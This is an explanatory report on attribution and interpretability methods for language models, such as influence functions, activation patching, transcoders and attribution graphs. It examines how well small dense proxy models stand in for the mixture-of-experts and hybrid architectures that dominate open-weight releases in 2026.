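# Which model architectures attribution research studies, and how well they represent deployed language models

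## What attribution research explains and what language models are built from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Attribution research traces a model's output to its causes, which may lie in the training examples, in the parts of the network that were active when the model produced the output, or in the words of the prompt. Safety researchers use it, for instance, to find the training data behind a model's harmful advice.

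Researchers often cannot do this work on the model they care about most, because a deployed model may be closed or too large to retrain or analyze internally. Instead, they study a smaller or more accessible model, the proxy model, and apply their conclusions to the deployed one, the target model. Most proxies so far have been small dense transformers, the simplest form of the standard architecture. Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download) differ from that form in at least one way. To judge whether a conclusion also holds for the target model, readers need to know what each method requires of a model and which parts of a model can differ.

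### Three kinds of attribution on one prompt

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put the three kinds of attribution into one framework. Each kind is a function that scores each possible cause of one output, and they differ only in whether those causes are training examples, internal components, or input features.

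The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), can serve as an example for all three. The paper studied Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, continues the prompt with "an", which fits the word "accountant" that should follow.

Training-data attribution estimates how the probability of "an" would change if a given training example were removed or given more weight. A web page with many sentences of the form "she is an accountant" would probably score high. Component attribution locates the parts of the network that produced "an". Hanna and Ameisen found internal features in Qwen3-14B that represent "accountant" and raise the probability of "an" before "accountant" appears. Input attribution divides the prediction among the tokens of the prompt.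 Here "financial" and "records" presumably account for most of it, since nothing else in the prompt suggests an accountant. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines input attribution as decomposing a single prediction into per-feature contributions, typically a list of real numbers.

Zhang and colleagues show that the same techniques recur in all three kinds of attribution. Researchers can remove a cause and measure how the output changes. They can take a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to the cause. Or they can fit a linear model to the results of many removals and use its coefficients as the scores. Removal is the most direct technique and usually needs the most computation, especially for training data, where it requires retraining the model.

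Input attribution takes the least compute of any kind of attribution, and it supports the weakest conclusions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most input attribution methods, including all those that use gradients, compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these count as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, report that different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's parameters. The second defect is a serious problem for comparing models, because a method that hardly depends on the parameters will give similar results on a proxy and a target whether or not the two work alike.

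### Influence functions

The exact way to score a training example is to leave it out, retrain, and compare the two models. Nobody can afford this for every example in a large training set. Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, estimate the result from the trained model alone. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example $z$ on a behaviour $\phi$ as

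$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss (how badly the model predicts an example), and $\phi$ for any differentiable measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "an" after the prompt.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the training loss on $z$. Training on $z$ moves the parameters against this gradient, hence the minus sign. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training data, which describes curvature. Multiplying by this inverse makes the shift small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because moving far would sharply increase the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where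 the loss is flat. Together, these two factors give the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight on $z$. The first factor, the gradient of the output measure, converts that shift into a change in behaviour. If $\phi$ is the log-probability of "an", a positive score means that more weight on $z$ would make "an" more likely.

The curvature term is hard to compute exactly because the Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so practitioners approximate it. Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC, which works layer by layer with much smaller matrices, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work applied gradient-based methods to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation also assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have. The scores are therefore estimates that need to be checked against actual retraining. The usual measure,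 the linear datamodeling score, requires many retrained models, which is one reason this research uses small models.

A further worry is that influential examples often match the query in wording more than in meaning. Kowal and colleagues review evidence of this, including that BM25, a simple word-matching formula from search engines, can rival influence methods at tracing facts. To address the problem, they replace $\phi$ with the activation of an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". They fine-tuned two dense models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets in which half the examples were misaligned. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again, the unwanted trait fell substantially. The retraining makes this good evidence, but only for fine-tuning on small datasets.

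### One token through a dense transformer

Understanding component attribution requires knowing what a model's components are. The equations below follow Barez and colleagues and use the last token in the prompt, "is", as the example.

An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The model then passes this vector through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP).

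The attention layer brings in information from other tokens. It contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$, here the position of "is", meets the key at each position $t'$ up to and including its own, and the head turns the results into weights:

$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{s \le t}\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{s}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

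The dot product is large when the query and key match, and dividing it by the square root of the head's width $d_{\text{head}}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax takes the exponentials of the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "is". If the head puts a large weight on "financial", information about finance is then present at the last position, where the model produces the next token.

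The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

In a dense transformer, every token uses all the numbers in $W_1$ and $W_2$. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between tokens, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last block, a matrix turns the residual stream of "is" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

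Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers. Researchers can divide an output among components because of this. The sum leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer, but for a fixed input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant.

### From patching to attribution graphs

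The basic experiment in component attribution is activation patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components decide between "an" and "a". She runs the model on the prompt and stores its activations, the vectors that its components produce. Next, she runs it on a corrupted prompt of similar form, such as "Someone who handles broken pipes is", where "a" (for "a plumber") is right. She then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's output with its value from the first run. If this makes "an" more likely, that component carries some of the relevant information.

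The replacement can also go the other way, from a corrupted run into a clean one. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ in this form:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

$M$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation. Each candidate requires a separate run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient estimate and scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

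The important components and their connections form a circuit. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, partly because models contain redundant pathways. When researchers switch off one attention head, a later one may take over its work.

Heads and layers are also coarse units, and single neurons are little better, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that addresses this. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Researchers train it to keep the rebuilding error small while only a few entries of $z$ are active at a time. In the standard version the training objective is

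$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, and $\lambda$ sets the price of active entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and many features turn out to match a concept that a person can name. But the dictionary of features is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. Anyone who compares the features of two models needs this as a baseline, since two dictionaries from a single model already disagree that much. They also note that most of the evidence on how SAE variants behave comes from two families of models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

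An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output using sparse features, so it can replace the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The resulting circuits are simpler, but training takes a lot of compute because the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth. Barez and colleagues put the time to train a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

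Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rather loose copy of the original. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local version. They add a correction for the error at every layer and fix the attention patterns (the weights $A_{t,t'}$) and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The local version's outputs then match the original's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear.

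An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, which is the activation of $s$ times the strength of the linear path between them. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

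Hanna and Ameisen used single-layer transcoders to compute a graph for the accountant prompt. In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features for saying that word, which in turn activate features that promote "an". To test this reading, they set the planning features to zero in cases where the model had succeeded, and its performance on "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where the model had failed, its performance rose. The test matters because a replacement model can produce the same output as the original through a different computation.

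Because a standard graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it shows what information passed from "financial" to "is" but not why a head at "is" gave weight to "financial". For some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from the AI company Anthropic, supplies "Sally". The standard graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model copied the name.

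Their extension relies on an attention score, before the softmax, being a product of two residual-stream vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, one at each position. In the Aunt Sally case, an important pair involved features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they scaled these features down in the relevant heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The extension covers only the scores and does not by itself explain how the softmax divides weight among positions.

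Many of these tools are now public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The standard method still assumes a feed-forward layer that a transcoder can imitate and an attention pattern that researchers can hold fixed.

### What separates architecture classes

An architecture class is a group of models that share the same kinds of layers, regardless of their size or training data. The classes relevant to this report differ in four kinds of design choice.

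- The feed-forward layers can be dense, or they can form a mixture of experts, in which a small router selects a few sub-networks for each token and the rest stay idle.
- Softmax attention can keep separate keys and values for every head, share them among groups of heads (grouped-query attention), or compress them into a shorter vector (multi-head latent attention).
- Some or all of the softmax attention layers can give way to recurrent layers, which compress the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, and a model that interleaves the two is a hybrid.
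- Smaller choices concern where and how the model normalises the residual stream, how it encodes the position of a token, and which nonlinear function the feed-forward layer applies.

Real models combine these. Barez and colleagues mention Llama 3, which combines grouped-query attention with a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, and DeepSeek-V3, which combines multi-head latent attention with a mixture of experts. Small choices can matter too. Rotary position encoding, which is very common, makes the product of query and key depend on the tokens' positions. Kamath and colleagues point out that attention scores then contain positional information that is absent from the residual stream.

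Some kinds of attribution depend on these choices more than others. Deleting a word from the prompt works on any model, even a closed one. Influence functions need gradients and a workable approximation of the curvature, and an unfamiliar type of layer may require a new approximation. Component attribution depends on architecture the most, because its results are about specific parts of the model. For example, a claim about the feed-forward layer in block 12 has to be reinterpreted before it can be tested on a model whose block 12 holds 128 experts.

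### Representativeness

Whether a studied model is representative of deployed models depends on the claim, so the same model may represent them well for one claim and poorly for another. A studied model represents a target model for a particular claim to the extent that evidence for the claim in the studied model is good evidence for it in the target model.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the choice between "a" and "an". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Yet the 4B and 8B models also had features for the planned word, and boosting those features made "an" more likely. The 8B model is therefore a fair stand-in for the 14B on the claim that features for a planned word help to select the article, but a bad one on the claim that the model reliably selects the right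 article. The two smallest models seldom had such features active and would mislead on both claims. All of these models are dense transformers from one family, so sharing an architecture class did not ensure that one model represented another well.

The same study also tested whether a finding about a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, holds in Qwen3. Earlier work had found that when Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, a feature for the rhyming word shapes the line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models often selected a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of building the line towards it. The Qwen3 models would therefore have been poor proxies for Haiku in studying long-range planning. We cannot tell why from this comparison, because the models may differ in size, architecture and training data all at once.

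How well a finding about one model carries over to others depends partly on how detailed the finding is. Barez and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about independently trained models. Under weak universality, models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak version, since similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models and scales. They find less support for the strong version, since recent work has found the usual measures of similarity to be fragile. If that is right, "the model copies a name by finding its earlier occurrence" may hold for many models, but researchers would have to find the exact direction that encodes the name, or the heads that copy it, again in each model.

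## Finding out which architectures are deployed

Whether a proxy resembles deployed models depends on how a researcher measures deployment. She can count the models that developers release, the times people download them, or the tokens the models produce for users, and these measures give different results. Mixtures of experts make up most new releases, small dense models are downloaded most, and public figures on tokens suggest that larger models lead by that measure.

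### Downloads and tokens served

Hugging Face is the main website for publishing open-weight models and hosts more than two million of them, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of its download history. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, found that among models with a stated size, those below one billion parameters made up 83% of downloads to date, and those above 100 billion about 1%. In 2026, models above 70 billion made up 3% of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) attributes the same 83% figure to Hugging Face's own mid-year analysis, so the two reports probably use the same data.

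These figures are a poor guide to language model use, because many of the small models on the site do not generate text. The most downloaded model in Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, a snapshot from July 2026, is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. It turns sentences into vectors for tasks such as searching for similar passages. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) provide better figures for text generators. They found that people downloaded Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters more than 750 million times in 2025. Downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 passed 500 million. Both families are dense, so small dense transformers do lead in downloads of text generators.

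Download counts measure how often a model's files are transferred, not how much the model is used. An automated test system may download the same small model thousands of times, and a company may need to download a very large model only once to serve it to a million customers. Downloads also lag behind releases. The AI Wire reports that by August, no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded.

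Tokens served are closer to actual use, but there is little public data on them. The main source is OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and sorted open models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large. The share of small models fell, while medium ones gained a lot of use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, disputes what this decline means. The objection is reasonable, because small models can run on a laptop or a company's own server, and OpenRouter's data excludes those tokens.

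Large mixtures of experts are also popular on OpenRouter. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token, was far more popular there in February than two other new flagships, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. He also explains that such figures are biased because most people who use closed models, and many who use open ones, go straight to the developer's platform. OpenRouter's traffic is therefore a poor guide to the balance between closed and open models, and only a rough guide to which open models people use.

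The right measure depends on the claim. Download counts suit claims about models that people run on their own machines, such as how easily someone could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Token counts suit claims about what most users encounter. Releases are the best guide to the architectures attribution methods will have to handle next, and the easiest to sort by architecture, because developers publish the design along with the parameters.

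### Reading an architecture from its files

The developer of an open-weight model usually describes its design in a technical report or model card. The release also includes a configuration file, config.json, which software uses to build the network before loading the parameters. If the file and the report differ about the layers, the file is usually more reliable, because the parameters would not load properly into a network with the wrong layers.

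SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses chips and AI infrastructure, collects such details in *Model Architectures* for the models whose inference speed it tests. For example, its entry on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 93 layers. Only the first has an ordinary feed-forward network, so the other 92 have experts. Full softmax attention is used in 24 layers (every fourth layer from 4 to 92, and layer 93), and the remaining 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a kind of recurrent layer. According to the model card, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token.

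Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, released in February 2026, can be worked through in the same way. The numbers are in Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, an online gallery with a fact sheet for each model. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token, so its active share is

$$\frac{17}{397} \approx 4.3\%$$

The model doesn't use the other 380 billion parameters for that token, though it may use some of them for the next one. Of its 60 layers, 45 are Gated DeltaNet, another kind of recurrent layer, and 15 are softmax attention. Qwen3.5 is therefore both a mixture of experts and a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers.

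The fact sheet also suggests that Alibaba made the second change to save memory. A softmax attention layer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Raschka puts the memory needed at 30 KiB per token for Qwen3.5 and 188 KiB for Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts from the previous generation with 94 attention layers. Both figures work out to 2 KiB per softmax attention layer, so the saving comes entirely from having fewer of these layers. For a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest that Qwen3.5 handles by default, the keys and values take up 7.5 GiB, compared with 47 GiB at the older model's rate.

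Parameter counts are not always comparable, because developers and trackers do not all count the same things. Raschka lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 125 billion parameters, with 4.8% active. SemiAnalysis lists it at 176 billion, with 3.4% active, because it also counts a 51-billion-parameter table that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. The number of active parameters can also depend on what a model is doing. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

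The word "hybrid" is also ambiguous. SemiAnalysis applies it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which combines two forms of compressed attention and has no recurrent layers. Raschka classifies the same model as an ordinary mixture of experts. The list of a model's layers is a more reliable way to tell whether it has recurrent layers than the label.

A model's name is also not enough to identify its architecture. DeepSeek R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3 but was trained differently. Mistral Small 3.1 is a dense model with 24 billion parameters, while Mistral Small 4 is a mixture of experts with 119 billion. The architecture can change even between minor versions. Raschka (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that when Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, it kept the 69 recurrent layers but changed the type of attention in the other 24. Anyone who reports a finding about a model should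 therefore give the exact release.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Five models from Raschka's gallery illustrate the main steps. The last column gives the memory each model needs per token to store keys and values.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention and recurrent layers | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 48 softmax attention | 300 KiB |
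| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | all | 32 softmax attention | 128 KiB |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 61 latent attention | 68.6 KiB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion (4.3%) | 45 recurrent, 15 softmax attention | 30 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 69 recurrent, 24 latent attention | 27 KiB |

Llama 3 differs from GPT-2 in many details but keeps the same overall design. It encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 learns a vector for each position. It also uses grouped-query attention, a simpler normalisation and a gated feed-forward layer. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, calls such changes minor refinements and wonders whether developers have mostly been polishing the same foundations. This description is fair for component attribution, because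 every block in Llama 3 still has attention heads and one feed-forward layer, and every token still passes through all of them.

DeepSeek V3 was a larger break, taking the existing mixture-of-experts approach further. In all but the first three blocks, 256 experts replace the single feed-forward layer, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert is always active. At its launch, V3 outperformed the largest Llama 3, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, while using about an eleventh as many parameters per token. Other developers adopted V3's design. Raschka describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 as essentially a scaled-up V3 and Mistral Large 3 as a near-clone.

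Recurrent layers appeared in the largest models later. Alibaba tried them in September 2025 in Qwen3-Next, an offshoot of its main line, and brought them to the main line five months later with Qwen3.5. Raschka explains that these models keep some attention layers because a Gated DeltaNet layer retrieves specific earlier content less precisely than full attention does. Kimi K3, which is seven times the size of Qwen3.5, uses nearly the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers.

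Some developers do not use recurrent layers. The Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer with its M2 model in October 2025 and kept it in M2.5. Its M3, from June 2026, instead uses sparse attention, where each token attends to a selection of earlier tokens, in 57 of its 60 layers. In 60 of the 70 layers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, each token attends only to the 128 most recent tokens, and in the other ten it can attend to all earlier tokens. In October 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the highest score of the models in Raschka's gallery on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Developers have largely agreed on using experts, but they still use different methods to reduce the computation that long texts require.

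A more recent change affects the residual stream, the running sum that most component attribution relies on. Four models from August and September 2026 (GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Tencent's Hy4-preview and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash) have four parallel streams or branches instead of one. These models mix the streams as they run, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. A method that divides the output among layers would also have to track the mixing. It is too early to tell whether this design will spread.

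### A tally of open-weight models

Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* is a convenient starting point. The version of 18 October 2026 lists 75 models by the share of their parameters that they use for each token. The shares range from 2.9% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to 20.8% for Mellum2 Thinking, a small coding model from JetBrains. The median is 5.5%, and 59 models use less than a tenth. Raschka labels 20 of the 75 models hybrid. Of these, 19 have recurrent layers in the strict sense, and the other, Liquid AI's LFM2.5 8B, combines attention with convolutions.

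Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) indicates that he made this table for sparse models, so it cannot be used to estimate how common dense models are. That estimate requires the full gallery, which had 111 models at the time. Sorting its fact sheets by date and type gives the following counts.

| Type | Before 2026 | 2026 | 2026, at least 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
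| Mixture of experts, not hybrid | 18 | 38 | 29 |
| Mixture of experts, hybrid | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Dense, not hybrid | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Dense, hybrid | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Recurrent only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 39 | 72 | 41 |

About three quarters of the 72 models from 2026 are mixtures of experts, including all 41 large ones. Twenty-three of the 72 are hybrids, or 20 excluding three LFM2.5 models that use convolutions. Eleven of the 72 are dense transformers without recurrent layers, the kind of model that most attribution research has used, and the largest of these has 31 billion parameters.

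The counts depend on which models Raschka chooses to include, and he added some of the older dense ones, such as Llama 3 8B, as points of comparison for newer designs. The column for earlier years is therefore not a fair sample, and the fall in the share of dense models from 17 of 39 to 11 of 72 may overstate or understate the real change. The gallery also describes only the part of a model that processes text.

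Another problem is that several models can share an architecture. Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all share one, so it counts four times. Ember-1, from Fireworks AI, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and INTELLECT-3 is a further-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air. Such models should perhaps count once for component attribution, but they are separate targets for training-data attribution because their training data differ.

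Counting developers instead of models shows that repetition does not distort the overall result much. Twenty-one developers account for the 41 large models of 2026, and two of them, Fireworks AI and NaiveAI, only adapted another company's model. The other 19 all released mixtures of experts. Six of those 19 (Alibaba, InclusionAI, Moonshot, NVIDIA, Upstage and Z.ai) released at least one hybrid. That is about a third of developers, close to the share of models that are hybrids (12 of 41).

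SemiAnalysis's list of models it considers worth testing for large-scale serving provides a partial check. It has 16 distinct entries, some of which group several versions. Fourteen are mixtures of experts. The other two are Qwen3.8 27B, which is dense but hybrid, and Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024, the only plain dense transformer on the list. This list is also a selection, and it doesn't show how many tokens each model produces.

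Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covered 138 models by December 2026. Only four use the oldest type of attention, found in GPT-2, in which every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention or a close variant is used in 96 models, and latent attention in 36. In 46 models, some layers attend only to nearby tokens. DeltaNet or related recurrent layers appear in 23 models, and Mamba or similar layers in another nine. A model can belong to more than one of these groups.

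### Dense models that developers still release

Developers still release dense models, but now in small and medium sizes. The largest dense model from 2026 in the gallery is Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April. It has 60 layers. Each token attends only to nearby tokens in 50 of them and to the whole text in the other ten. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, from the same month, is closer to the Llama design, with 64 layers of ordinary grouped-query attention. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense model with about 30 billion parameters, in August.

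Qwen3.8 27B, also from August, has dense feed-forward layers, but Raschka and SemiAnalysis both report that only 16 of its 64 layers use attention and the other 48 use Gated DeltaNet. It therefore resembles a dense transformer for studying feed-forward features, but not for studying how information moves between tokens.

Models below 5 billion parameters vary more than the label "dense" suggests. Cisco's Antares 1B, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, has a conventional design. Raschka explains in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Nanbeige 4.2 3B instead passes each token through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the computation of 44 layers with the parameters of 22. A researcher who switches off one attention head in such a model removes it from both passes unless she handles the passes separately.

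Plain dense models also lag well behind in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index as Raschka lists it in October 2026, the best of them, Muse Glimmer, has 17.5 points and Gemma 4 31B has 13.9, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 46.3. Architecture is probably not the main reason, since Qwen3.8 27B reaches 33.7 with dense feed-forward layers and fewer parameters than either Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 31B. The gap still matters for anyone who uses a plain dense model as a proxy, because if a finding fails to carry over to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the cause could be the experts, the difference in size, or the difference in capability.

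### What developers disclose about closed models

Closed models have no public configuration files, and their developers say little about the architecture. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI described the model as transformer-style but declined to give further architectural details, including the model's size. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) identifies Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer but does not give the number of experts or parameters.

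Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some indirect evidence about its architecture. Kamath and colleagues split that model's attention scores into pairs of features before the softmax, which they could only do if at least some of its layers use softmax attention. Their experiments don't show whether the feed-forward layers are dense. All these statements and experiments concern models that their developers have since replaced, and none shows how the current products work.

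Open models from the same companies can provide evidence about the architectures they deploy, though how much varies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a mixture of experts that uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. OpenAI therefore trains such models and considers them good enough to publish, but ChatGPT may not run on a larger version of the same design, because a company may well choose a different architecture for a model that outsiders will run on their own hardware.

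It is hard to infer the design of Gemini from Google's open models. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 both as a dense model with 31 billion parameters and as a mixture of experts with about 25 billion. The two differ at least in their feed-forward layers, so they would suggest different designs for Gemini.

Evidence is stronger when a company publishes a model it has used in a product, because outsiders can inspect the model directly. Raschka describes xAI's Grok 2.5 as a rare example. xAI published the model's parameters in August 2025, when it was already an older model. They showed a mixture of experts with fewer and larger experts than DeepSeek V3.

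Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, may be a similar case. It is a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and has no recurrent layers. SemiAnalysis lists it and Muse Spark 1.3 as one entry with one set of specifications. If the two share an architecture, researchers can study the design of a current product directly. But the grouping is SemiAnalysis' own, and a shared name is weak evidence of a shared architecture, as the two versions of Mistral Small show. Even if the architectures are identical, the parameters may differ, so a claim about a particular feature or circuit would still need to be tested on the product.

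Most large closed models are probably mixtures of experts. Every large open-weight model from 2026 in Raschka's gallery is one, and developers of closed models have the same reason to save computation on each token. Their attention layers are much harder to guess. Only about a third of the developers of large open models have adopted recurrent layers, and the rest use several other methods to reduce the computation that long texts require. A finding that depends on how a model moves information between tokens is therefore harder to extend to a closed model than one that depends only on the model having experts.

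## Choosing a family of models to study

A researcher who lacks the access she needs to the model she cares about has to study a different one. Her choice depends first on her method. Training-data attribution requires the training data, while component attribution requires the parameters but not the data. Developers have released both for only a few model families, most of which are dense.

### What each method needs

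Component attribution requires a model's weights but not its training data. Meta has not published the data behind Llama, but in *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Other text works because it only has to produce typical activations. In practice, it matters more whether someone has already trained SAEs or transcoders for the model, since that step often takes the most compute.

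For training-data attribution, the choice of model depends on the stage of training being studied. Researchers studying fine-tuning supply the data themselves, so they can use any open-weight model. Kowal and colleagues did this, as did Schoenegger and Roth (2026). In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Researchers studying pretraining need the pretraining corpus, for example to find which web pages led a model to predict "accountant" after "financial records".

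Some methods also need intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that the developer saved during training. TracIn, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, adds up the effect of an example $z$ over the course of training. In the notation used earlier for influence functions, its score is

$$\text{score}(z,\phi) = -\sum_{c} \eta_c \,\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta_c)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta_c)$$

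where $\theta_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps at that point. Each term estimates how far a training step on $z$ at that checkpoint would move the behaviour. With only the final parameters, the sum shrinks to one term. If the developer also publishes the order of the data, the researcher knows which checkpoints came before the model first saw $z$.

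Checkpoints and a known data order also allow partial retraining. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) went back to late checkpoints, changed the remaining data so that most pronouns were feminine, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training. The retrained models showed less gender bias on their chosen benchmark. This method directly tests the effect of a kind of data, with a fraction of the compute of a full run.

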